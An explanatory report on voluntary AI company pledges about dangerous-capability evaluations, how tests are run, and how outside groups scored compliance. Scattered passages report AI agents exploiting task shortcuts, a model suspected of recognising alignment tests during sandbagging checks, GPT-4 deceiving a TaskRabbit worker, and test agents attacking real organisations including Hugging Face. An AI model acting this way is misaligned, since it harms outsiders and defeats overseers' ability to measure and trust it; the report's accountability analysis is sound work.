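# Voluntary industry commitments to safer high-risk AI evaluations: what they have delivered and how they are monitored

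## What a high-risk evaluation is and what makes a pledge checkable

Before AI companies release a powerful model, they and others run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or building a biological weapon. Some of these are high-risk evaluations, meaning the tests themselves could cause harm because testers run a capable model with its safeguards lowered, with internet access, or both. Since 2023, companies have made a series of voluntary commitments about this testing, which are public pledges that no law requires them to make. It is often hard to find out whether a company has kept a pledge, partly because of how the tests work and partly because of how companies word their pledges.

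*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of the idea, written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It lists nine capabilities worth testing for, including hacking, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to break out of its developer's systems, earn money and rent computers to run more AI systems.

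### How testers run an evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers fund, describes starting with threat modelling, in which staff work out who might use a model to do harm and how. It helps to find the step where most attackers get stuck. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the forum's guide to industry practice, gives the example of laboratory skill. If experts think a novice who wants a biological weapon would fail at the lab work, testers should ask whether the model enables novices to do it.

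Then someone has to build a safe stand-in for the dangerous task, since nobody can ask volunteers to make a real pathogen. The cheapest option is to use standard question sets to compare the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe, which takes days. Tests of a particular sticking point take from a few days to a couple of weeks. The most realistic and most expensive option is a simulation. Novices attempt a harmless version of the steps, some with the model's help and some with ordinary online resources, and testers compare the success rates. For cyberattacks, testers often use a cyber range, a simulated network with a piece of protected data (the "flag") hidden inside. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task by itself, then tries to find the flag.

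A model only produces text, so testers wrap it in software, called a harness, that passes its commands to tools, keeps its notes and lets it retry after a failure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes evidence that choices about the test setup can change the result a great deal. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised the budget in one cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at 100 million. A score on a test like this therefore describes what the model did with that harness and budget, and the model may be able to score much higher.

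Publicly available models refuse many harmful requests, and developers add classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. If testers leave these safeguards on, a low score could mean that the model can't do the task or only that it refused or was blocked. The difference matters because attackers can sometimes get around refusals with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) or a little retraining. Developers therefore keep "low-refusal" or "helpful-only" versions of their models for testing, and they let some trusted testers turn off the classifiers. The argument for internet access is similar. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute allowed internet access in its cyber tests so that agents could download tools and work under conditions close to those of a capable human attacker.

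Even when an agent either finds the flag or doesn't, its raw score can overstate or understate its ability. The research group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set level of reliability. Its raw estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks. Scores can also be too low when a model refuses a task, when files are missing, or when the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. When the evaluator Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, the model answered correctly even though it had reason to think high scores might block its release. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, which makes the result less reassuring.

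A capability score is best read as a lower bound, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends, because testers may always have missed a better prompt or harness. The paper also argues for publishing what the model can do with and without its safeguards. OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim they tested, the exact system, the budget, the methods they used to draw out the capability, and their checks for distorted scores. The results then go to whoever decides on release. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a set level.

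### Why the test is itself a hazard

In a high-risk cyber evaluation, testers instruct a capable model to break into a system. They give it the tools to do so, remove the filters that would block it, and provide a live internet connection through which it can reach other people's computers. Each of these choices makes sense for measurement, but together they remove most of what protects outsiders when the same model runs in an ordinary product. The remaining protections are the testers' containment, meaning the technical limits that keep the model's actions inside the test, and the model's own judgment of where the test ends.

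In July 2026, agents in one of UK AISI's tests acted against real people and organisations. They didn't have to break out of the sandbox (the sealed-off computer environment) to do it, because AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection. AISI also thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. If so, a badly specified task can make a test dangerous as well as inaccurate.

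All of this was foreseeable. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues wrote a short passage on "harms during the course of evaluation". Their example was a test of GPT-4 in which evaluators used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. They added that a poorly managed test of whether a model can spread by itself could end with the model spreading.

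Cutting the network connection makes a test safer but may make the score falsely low. I don't think any setting avoids this trade-off entirely, though careful network controls can greatly reduce it.

### Who runs the tests

Developers do most high-risk evaluations themselves. They know their models best and have the deepest access to them. Most keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models.

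Governments also run tests. UK AISI works with developers by agreement, and its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Microsoft announced partnerships with both in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The think tank CEPA reports that the US government has also run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026.

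Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both company and government, such as METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides their work into checking a developer's own tests, trying different methods to see whether the conclusions hold, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The Forum also acknowledged that few organisations could do this work and that no technical standards for it existed.

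Their independence has limits. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and those companies also give it model access and tokens. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding such work amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. A newer arrangement puts evaluators inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

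### A promise to test and a promise to test safely

Companies have made two quite different promises that are easy to confuse because both are about "safety" and "evaluations".

Companies have made two kinds of promise about high-risk evaluations. The first is to test for dangerous capabilities at all. The commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 included having people inside and outside the company probe their models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking. Safety frameworks contain similar promises, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework. The second is to run the tests without hurting anyone. OpenAI (2026) made a promise of this kind in August, when it committed to working with others on "shared practices for conducting high-risk evaluations safely". Its list of matters for review suggests what such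 a promise covers: who approves internet access, how testers isolate the model and handle passwords, who watches the run, what makes them stop it, and whom they tell if something goes wrong.

A company can keep a promise to test its models while breaking a promise to test them safely, for example by testing every model with the filters off, on the open internet and without supervision. A company that runs no tests will have no testing accidents, but it has broken the promise to test. Developers often publish test results in the documents they release with a new model, whereas good containment leaves outsiders almost nothing to examine. The public mostly hears about containment when it has failed and somebody has chosen to disclose the failure.

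### Seven things to look for in a pledge

Take two pledges by an invented company, Alder. In March it announces:

> By 30 June, the security firm Birch will inspect the network isolation of every cyber evaluation in which our newest model has internet access. We will publish Birch's full findings by 31 July. If we miss either date, we will stop these evaluations until the overdue inspection or publication is complete.

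A week later it adds:

> We will keep working with our partners to make evaluations safer as our models improve.

| Feature | The Birch pledge | The partners pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises | Alder | Alder, perhaps with its partners |
| What act | An inspection, then publication | "Keep working" |
| Which models or tests | Cyber evaluations of the newest model with internet access | "Evaluations" |
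| By when | 30 June and 31 July | No date |
| What evidence Alder will publish | Birch's full findings | None |
| Who checks | Birch | Nobody |
| What happens on failure | Alder stops these evaluations | Nothing |

On 1 August anyone can check Alder's website to see whether the findings are there. There is no date on which anyone can check the partners pledge in this way. A single meeting would arguably keep it, and it's hard to think of anything that would break it, short of Alder giving up on the subject altogether. Even an honest Alder employee with access to every file couldn't say whether the company was keeping that pledge.

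A pledge can be checkable and still have weaknesses. The Birch pledge leaves out biology tests and older models. Alder presumably pays Birch, and readers would have to trust that Birch saw every evaluation.

The seven features also don't matter equally. If a pledge contains no definite act, there is nothing to check. If it has an act but no date, an outsider may find that the company has kept it but can hardly ever find that the company has broken it, since the work may still be under way. (OpenAI's August promise to review its approach to outside testing gave a rough date, "in the coming weeks".) If the scope is vague, the company can choose the model for which the pledge is easiest to keep. A pledge with no penalty can still be checked, but the company faces little consequence for breaking it.

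In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) score 16 companies on their 2023 promises and give similar advice. They recommend that commitments be precise, tailored to the company, and publicly verifiable, for instance through a report six months later on what the company did.

### Four verdicts

A pledge counts as *kept* if public evidence shows that the company did what it promised, for the models or tests it named, by the date it gave. The company's own statements count as evidence, but weaker evidence than an outsider's. A pledge can count as kept even if the company would have done the same thing without it. *Partly or late* means that the company did some of what it promised, or did all of it after the deadline.

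A verdict of *broken* requires evidence that the company failed to do what it pledged or did the opposite. Silence usually isn't enough, unless the company promised to publish something. If Alder's findings haven't appeared by 1 August, for example, that pledge is broken. The remaining verdict, *cannot be determined from public evidence*, is common.

The White House commitments were hard to check partly because they gave no definite criteria for success, so Wang and colleagues had to turn them into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of 480 answers. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, such as "empowering trust and safety teams", and to differences in how much detail companies publish.

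Even when a pledge is clearly worded, the evidence that a company kept it may not be public. Only one of the eight White House commitments included a promise to publish information. A score of zero from Wang and colleagues therefore means that they found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise in private.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because detailed results could show a hostile government what is possible, and criminals could use testers' techniques for drawing out dangerous capabilities. Contracts also limit what testers can disclose. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes contract excerpts that require outside testers to get written approval before they publish and make the terms of the agreement confidential. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers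 have published after it, but outsiders can't tell what it removed. Even a serious incident doesn't guarantee full disclosure. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) still identified facts that OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

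Evaluators can narrow the gap without revealing secrets. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated publicly that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but they at least know how much the redactions matter.

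## The first pledges to test for dangerous capabilities, 2023 to early 2025

At the White House on 21 July 2023, seven American companies made the first major pledge to test for dangerous capabilities. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an archived copy of the government's fact sheet. Two international summits in the next ten months each produced another text on testing, but only the last of the three texts set a deadline.

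### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the document behind the July announcement, contains eight commitments, two of which deal directly with evaluations. In the first commitment, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming for "all major public releases of new models within scope". Red-teaming means having people probe a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies promised to look closely at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, a model's ability to copy itself, and social harms such as bias. In the sixth commitment, they promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run. The reports would include results on dangerous capabilities only to the extent that it was responsible to disclose them.

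It's clear who made the commitments and roughly what they promised, but less clear which models were covered. The commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. If "current" meant July 2023, the companies had promised to test every later model that was more powerful than GPT-4. If it meant the time of each release, they had promised to test only a model that was more powerful than all its rivals, and the company in second place could release a very capable model without having promised to test it. On either reading, the testing clause applied to public releases, so it didn't cover models that a company used only internally.

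The companies took on the commitments "immediately" and intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. No particular act had a deadline, so a company could publish its report months after a model's release without clearly breaking a commitment. Nobody was assigned to check compliance, and there was no penalty for failing. An Associated Press story published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), reported that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight. The closest provisions in the text are for outside experts to help with red-teaming and for rewards to outsiders who find flaws. Both are ways to find problems in a model, and a company could use them without outsiders learning whether it had kept its other promises.

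Eight more companies, among them Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, signed a revised version in September 2023. This version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covered any model more powerful than the best one the same company had already produced. A company whose models lagged well behind GPT-4 therefore had to test a more powerful new model even if it still lagged behind GPT-4, which the July text had not required.

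But the drafters also softened the testing clause. Companies now had to attend to weapons and hacking only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is a little circular, because a company may need to run the test to learn whether the model has the capability. The drafters also made red-teaming subject to privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. Companies negotiate their own contracts, so the exception for contractual obligations gave them some control over the limits of their promise.

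### Bletchley and the argument over access

The British government wanted to test models itself before companies released them. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give UK researchers early access to new models (Morrison, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*). In November, he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

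Sunak (2023) closed the summit by declaring a "landmark agreement". In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, he told delegates that governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release, and he welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), presented the outcome in similar terms but also quoted Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

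The text that came out of the session is much weaker than the speech. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement, the host's account of what a meeting concluded. It lists ten countries, the European Union and the companies present: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. These participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Developers accepted responsibility for testing their models, but no company promised in the statement to hand one over. Governments planned to build up their own ability to test models. The most definite promise was Britain's, to have its new AI Safety Institute ready in time to assess the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

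This difference caused trouble within six months. In April 2024 Politico reported that, of four major developers it described as having agreed to pre-release testing, three (OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic) had yet to give the institute access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very hard to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy every country separately and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. In May, Computer Weekly put the issue to the British government and asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. Its article *AI Seoul Summit* reports that a spokesperson replied by praising the new commitments from Seoul.

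Public evidence can't settle whether the three companies broke a pledge. The Bletchley statement contained no commitment they could have broken. Sunak's June announcement was more specific, but the public knew about the deal mainly from him, and he had an interest in making it sound good. The companies could have corrected him if they thought he had overstated it, though contradicting a prime minister is awkward. Without published terms, the public also couldn't tell what counted as access or when it was due.

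In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair wrote that the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. He didn't name the model or the companies.

### Seoul sets a date

On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists its 16 original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The pledge extended well beyond the companies that had gone to the White House, to include G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China.

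The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and to check whether a model had crossed one. If they couldn't bring the risk back below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. The White House commitments included no such thresholds or promise to withhold a model, so a company could keep them and still release a model that it had tested and found dangerous, as long as it wrote a report.

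The Seoul text is looser, however, on outside testing. The companies reaffirmed external red-teaming as a current best practice, but when they assess risk, they need to consider results from independent evaluators and governments only "as appropriate". They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company could keep that promise by saying that none do.

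Companies promised public transparency unless it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company judges the proportion for itself. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and the text includes no penalty. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported a sharp response from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They thought an evaluation means little if nobody can act on the result. They wanted the law to compel companies to give UK AISI their models, training data and documentation, and wanted regulators to have the power to block a release.

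Unlike earlier pledges, the Seoul commitments gave the public a specific document to look for and a date to expect it by. The companies undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France". *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the date of that summit, held in Paris, as 10 and 11 February 2025.

### Who published by the Paris summit

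By the time of the summit there were 20 signatories. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February, three days before the deadline, that Nvidia, the coding company Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined.

METR, whose staff had helped popularise the idea of safety frameworks, keeps a public list of them. In March 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with a framework, six signatories without one, and two (IBM and Samsung) that had published something else. The table combines this list with dates from other sources.

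| Signatory | What it had published | Seoul deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Frameworks dating from September 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 | Kept |
| Magic | A framework from July 2024 | Kept |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Frameworks public by March 2025 | Very probably kept |
| Nvidia | A framework public by March 2025 | Kept or slightly late |
| xAI | A draft in February 2025 | Partly, and late |
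| IBM | A summary of its existing AI governance | Partly |
| Samsung | A framework for AI that runs on devices | Partly |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No framework | Broken |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | No framework | Broken, after three days' notice |

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives the early dates, which show that Anthropic and OpenAI had met the main requirement of the Seoul commitments months before the summit.

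Other evidence suggests that the six companies in the third row had published by 10 February, though a count from March can't prove it. The address of Amazon's file appears to include the dates 7 and 9 February. More usefully, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) announced on 19 February, just after the deadline, that ten of the original 16 signatories had failed to fulfil at least one component of the pledge, and that six of those ten had earned an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, says the group's tracker listed six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short. METR's March list also has ten original signatories with a framework or draft and six without one. If the two groups were counting the same companies, all ten documents were out within days of the summit.

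xAI is the messiest case. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) places the company's draft at the February summit, while the copy that METR linked to carries the date 20 February. Either way it was only a draft. It applied to unspecified future models "not currently in development", and it left out how xAI would choose and carry out its safety measures. xAI then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and, according to The Midas Project, missed that too. By December 2025 METR had dropped the word "draft" from its entry, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) followed on the last day of the year.

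Sources disagree about whether Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had published a framework by November 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists the company as having published one that it was still putting into practice. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), also from November, found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one, and METR still listed Zhipu among the companies without a framework in December. The Future of Life Institute drew partly on companies' answers to a survey, which may explain the difference. Even if its listing was correct, Zhipu had missed the February deadline by months.

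According to the same paper on China, eight of the 20 signatories failed to honour the commitment, whereas METR counted six. The two extra companies are almost certainly IBM and Samsung. Counting them as failures is defensible, because the Seoul commitment called for a framework on severe risks and IBM's summary of its ordinary governance isn't one. METR was more lenient in March 2025 and described both companies' documents as similar to the others.

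Some frameworks published on time lacked elements that the companies had promised at Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting deployment, and seven had conditions for halting development, although the Seoul text calls for all three. Only the six from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three. Cohere's framework, for example, had no capability thresholds and dealt mainly with risks to the company's business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Even frameworks with all three elements could contain hedged commitments. In its February 2025 revision, Google said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

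In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) later judged the commitments in these documents so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. Outsiders could therefore check whether companies had published by the Seoul deadline, but publication mainly produced new promises, most of which were hard to check.

### What OpenAI reported to Paris

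OpenAI reported on its own progress for the summit in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. To meet the Seoul deadline, it relied on its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, which allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safety measures. OpenAI published a revised version later in 2025, as planned, and by December METR no longer listed the framework as a beta.

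OpenAI reported that METR and Apollo Research had helped with its risk assessments, and that the American and British institutes had tested its o1-preview and o1 models. It had also invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. On reporting, it pointed to its system cards, which describe a model's evaluations and limitations. It listed six since it had signed the White House commitments, including those for GPT-4o, o1 and the video generator Sora. In a separate statement on the web, OpenAI counted five since Seoul, including one for o3-mini.

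Most of this is easy to confirm, because the cards are public and the institutes announced their tests. But OpenAI released two products before the public could read their safety results. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and its progress report dates the card to August. By the time of that report, it had also launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, and promised a card "before we expand access". Since the White House text sets no deadline for these reports, OpenAI could list GPT-4o's card as a commitment it had met.

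The delay mattered because the results could be alarming, and people deciding how much to worry about a new tool would presumably want to know them when it comes out. METR's March comparison, for example, quotes OpenAI's finding that models like deep research, before safety measures, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

### Government access, 2024 to 2026

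On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, housed at the standards agency NIST, signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding that sets out how the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

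The agreements were a big step forward from the Bletchley statement because they specified which companies would act, what they would do, and that they would do it before release. But the announcement does not specify how long testers would have with a model, which could be anything from an afternoon to three months, or what would happen if a company released one without waiting. The institute could give feedback, but the announcement mentions no power to delay a launch.

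The British AI Security Institute lists joint evaluations with its American counterpart, before deployment, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of o1 in December. So Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the three companies that Politico had found holding back in April, were cooperating by the end of the year. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, the institute reported evaluating 16 models and listed Google DeepMind as a third partner. It's hard to know how much of this testing involved early access, because the institute also regularly tests models that are already public and doesn't publish all its results.

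The American institute had become CAISI by May 2026, when NIST announced its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit directives from the secretary of commerce and the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements also allowed testing in classified environments.

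Britain kept its access too, at least with some companies. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute released its findings six days after the announcement. Sunak had described this kind of arrangement in 2023, and it worked without a law requiring it. But it depended on Anthropic's willingness, and every other government outside the United States had to rely on what the company and the two institutes chose to publish.

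### Nothing on how to test safely

The White House, Bletchley and Seoul texts contain no specific promise to prevent the tests themselves from causing harm. The companies that signed the White House commitments agreed to examine whether models could "self-replicate", but the commitments include nothing on how to stop a model that succeeds. Shevlane and colleagues raised this danger the same year.

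The clauses that come closest to covering containment during tests concern model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At the White House and again at Seoul, companies promised to protect unreleased weights, mainly against theft and leaks. That does little for the owner of a server that an agent attacks during a test, since the agent can attack over the internet while its weights stay secure. At Bletchley, governments planned to develop best practices and shared methods for testing. These could have come to include containment, but the governments didn't mention it and set no date for the work.

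The Seoul commitments do not require signatories to isolate a model under test, supervise the run, stop it when something goes wrong or tell the people affected. It would therefore be very hard to show that a reckless test violated their wording. Such a test could arguably still violate their intent, because signatories promised to develop their models "responsibly" and to assess risks throughout a model's life, which includes evaluation.

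The frameworks that followed Seoul didn't fill the gap. METR sorted their contents into nine common elements, and containment during evaluations isn't among them. Seven of the 12 frameworks included the element "full capability elicitation", the intention to test without underestimating what a model can do. That aim gives testers a reason to lower safeguards, which makes containment matter more. CAISI's May 2026 announcement mentions models with their safeguards removed but also omits how testers would contain them.

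## How well the testing pledges were kept, 2025 to mid-2026

Between August 2025 and July 2026, three outside groups published scores for how AI companies were handling their safety promises. They relied mostly on what the companies had published and did not watch any company run a test, so a company's score depends heavily on how much it discloses. Journalists, campaigners and politicians pursued individual cases, such as a model that Google released before publishing its safety report and a framework that xAI delivered months late. These cases cover only a few companies, but they are easier to judge because they involve particular models and dates.

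### What the three groups scored

Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring whether companies kept a pledge. They used 30 yes-or-no questions to score the 15 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company got a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the question described. The researchers gathered documents by hand, used an AI search tool to look for more, and stopped at the end of 2024. For questions about a particular model, they looked only at the company's flagship.

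Stelling and colleagues, from the research group SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores well if it commits the company to specific, sensible actions, whether or not the company carries them out.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material up to 3 June 2026 and companies' answers to a survey. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the result.

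| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| What they scored | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | Written safety frameworks | Safety practices in general |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | Mean 52%, median 48% | Median 18% | Median D- |
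| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

The percentages are not comparable across columns. OpenAI's 83% means researchers found public evidence for 25 of 30 items on a fairly undemanding list. Anthropic's 34% means its written policy earned about a third of the available points against a standard that draws on much older industries.

The 16 companies scored an average of 35% on the White House red-teaming commitment, the most relevant figure for dangerous-capability testing. Seven got the point for internal red-teaming and eight for external red-teaming. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for covering all the risks the White House had listed. Six companies, including Apple and IBM, scored zero.

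That average makes the leading developers look worse than they were. The signatories included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which mainly sell software and aren't known for building the most powerful models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned 12 of their 18 red-teaming points, or 67%, though Amazon and Microsoft each earned only one of three. The other ten companies earned 5 of 30.

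Companies did better on public reporting, averaging 64%, but some of those points were easy to get. All 16 described what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers.

### Google's score, worked by hand

Wang and colleagues turned the White House promise on red-teaming into three questions, and Google's answers show how a document becomes a number.

The first source, Google's technical report on its Gemini models, describes in-house red-teaming for security, safety and privacy failures, so Google got the point for internal testing. It also got the point for external testing, because it had taken part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a contest for outside testers, and its report mentioned a small set of independent groups that had probed the models. It missed the point for coverage. The researchers found tests for weapons and social harms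 but none for the effects of tool use or of connecting the model to other systems, which the White House text also lists. Google scored two out of three, or 67%.

The researchers repeated this for the other seven commitments:

| White House commitment | Google's points |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2 of 3 |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 |
| Security of model weights | 1 of 3 |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 1 of 2 |
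| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 4 of 4 |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 of 4 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 |
| **Total** | **23 of 30** |

Google scores 23 points out of 30, or 77%, in the tables. If each commitment counts equally, however many questions it contains, Google gets 72%. The paper's text gives 80%, which matches neither figure. Microsoft's scores differ more, with 22 points, or 73%, in the tables but 83% in the text. The tables are probably right, because their 251 points out of a possible 480 produce the paper's average of 52%. They are the better source for comparing companies, though a difference of a few points shouldn't carry much weight.

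The total also weights the topics oddly. Labelling AI-made audio and images is worth four points and red-teaming only three, so a company could fail every question about red-teaming and still score 90%. Companies whose flagship models produced no audio or images automatically got all four labelling points, including Anthropic, which scored 24 in total.

### What a disclosure score misses

IBM and Cohere are the clearest example. IBM had hired an outside company to red-team its Granite models, but it published little about how the work was done, and the researchers gave it no point for external red-teaming. Cohere got the point for taking part in the same contest as Google. It's quite possible that IBM's models received more thorough outside testing than Cohere's, but the score can't be used to tell, because it is based on what companies have published and doesn't measure how good the testing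 was.

The researchers acknowledged this, but argued that companies which make a public promise to a government should be able to show what they have done to keep it. That seems a fair demand, though a zero isn't evidence that a company broke its promise.

The scores could also overstate what companies did, because the researchers used only what companies had deliberately disclosed and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. If a company published a good account of its testing and a newspaper then revealed that it had skipped the tests for its latest product, its score would stay the same. The researchers also gave credit for a step that fitted a commitment even if the company was doing something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platform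 prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

So a company's score can make its conduct look better or worse than it is, though it is hard to say how often this happens. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 39% for the other ten companies. It is plausible that leading developers test more, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. Google earned two points through its forum membership, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Two points add about 7 percentage points to a company's score, which is a fifth of the gap.

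The scorers also had to make difficult judgments. Google lost the point for coverage because its tests left out tool use. Anthropic received the point, although the printed reason mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use. Anthropic may have covered tool use in the underlying documents. The two scorers initially agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, but they would have agreed on about half by guessing if yes and no answers were evenly split.

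Eight of the companies had published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and some counted more actions as compliance than the researchers did. Meta cited its public documents about models as evidence of information sharing, but the researchers had already counted those under public reporting and wanted evidence of sharing beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but didn't specify that they covered its AI systems. The researchers preferred Anthropic's web page, which lists each commitment next to what the company has done about it, though they added that the page doesn't prove Anthropic met their standard.

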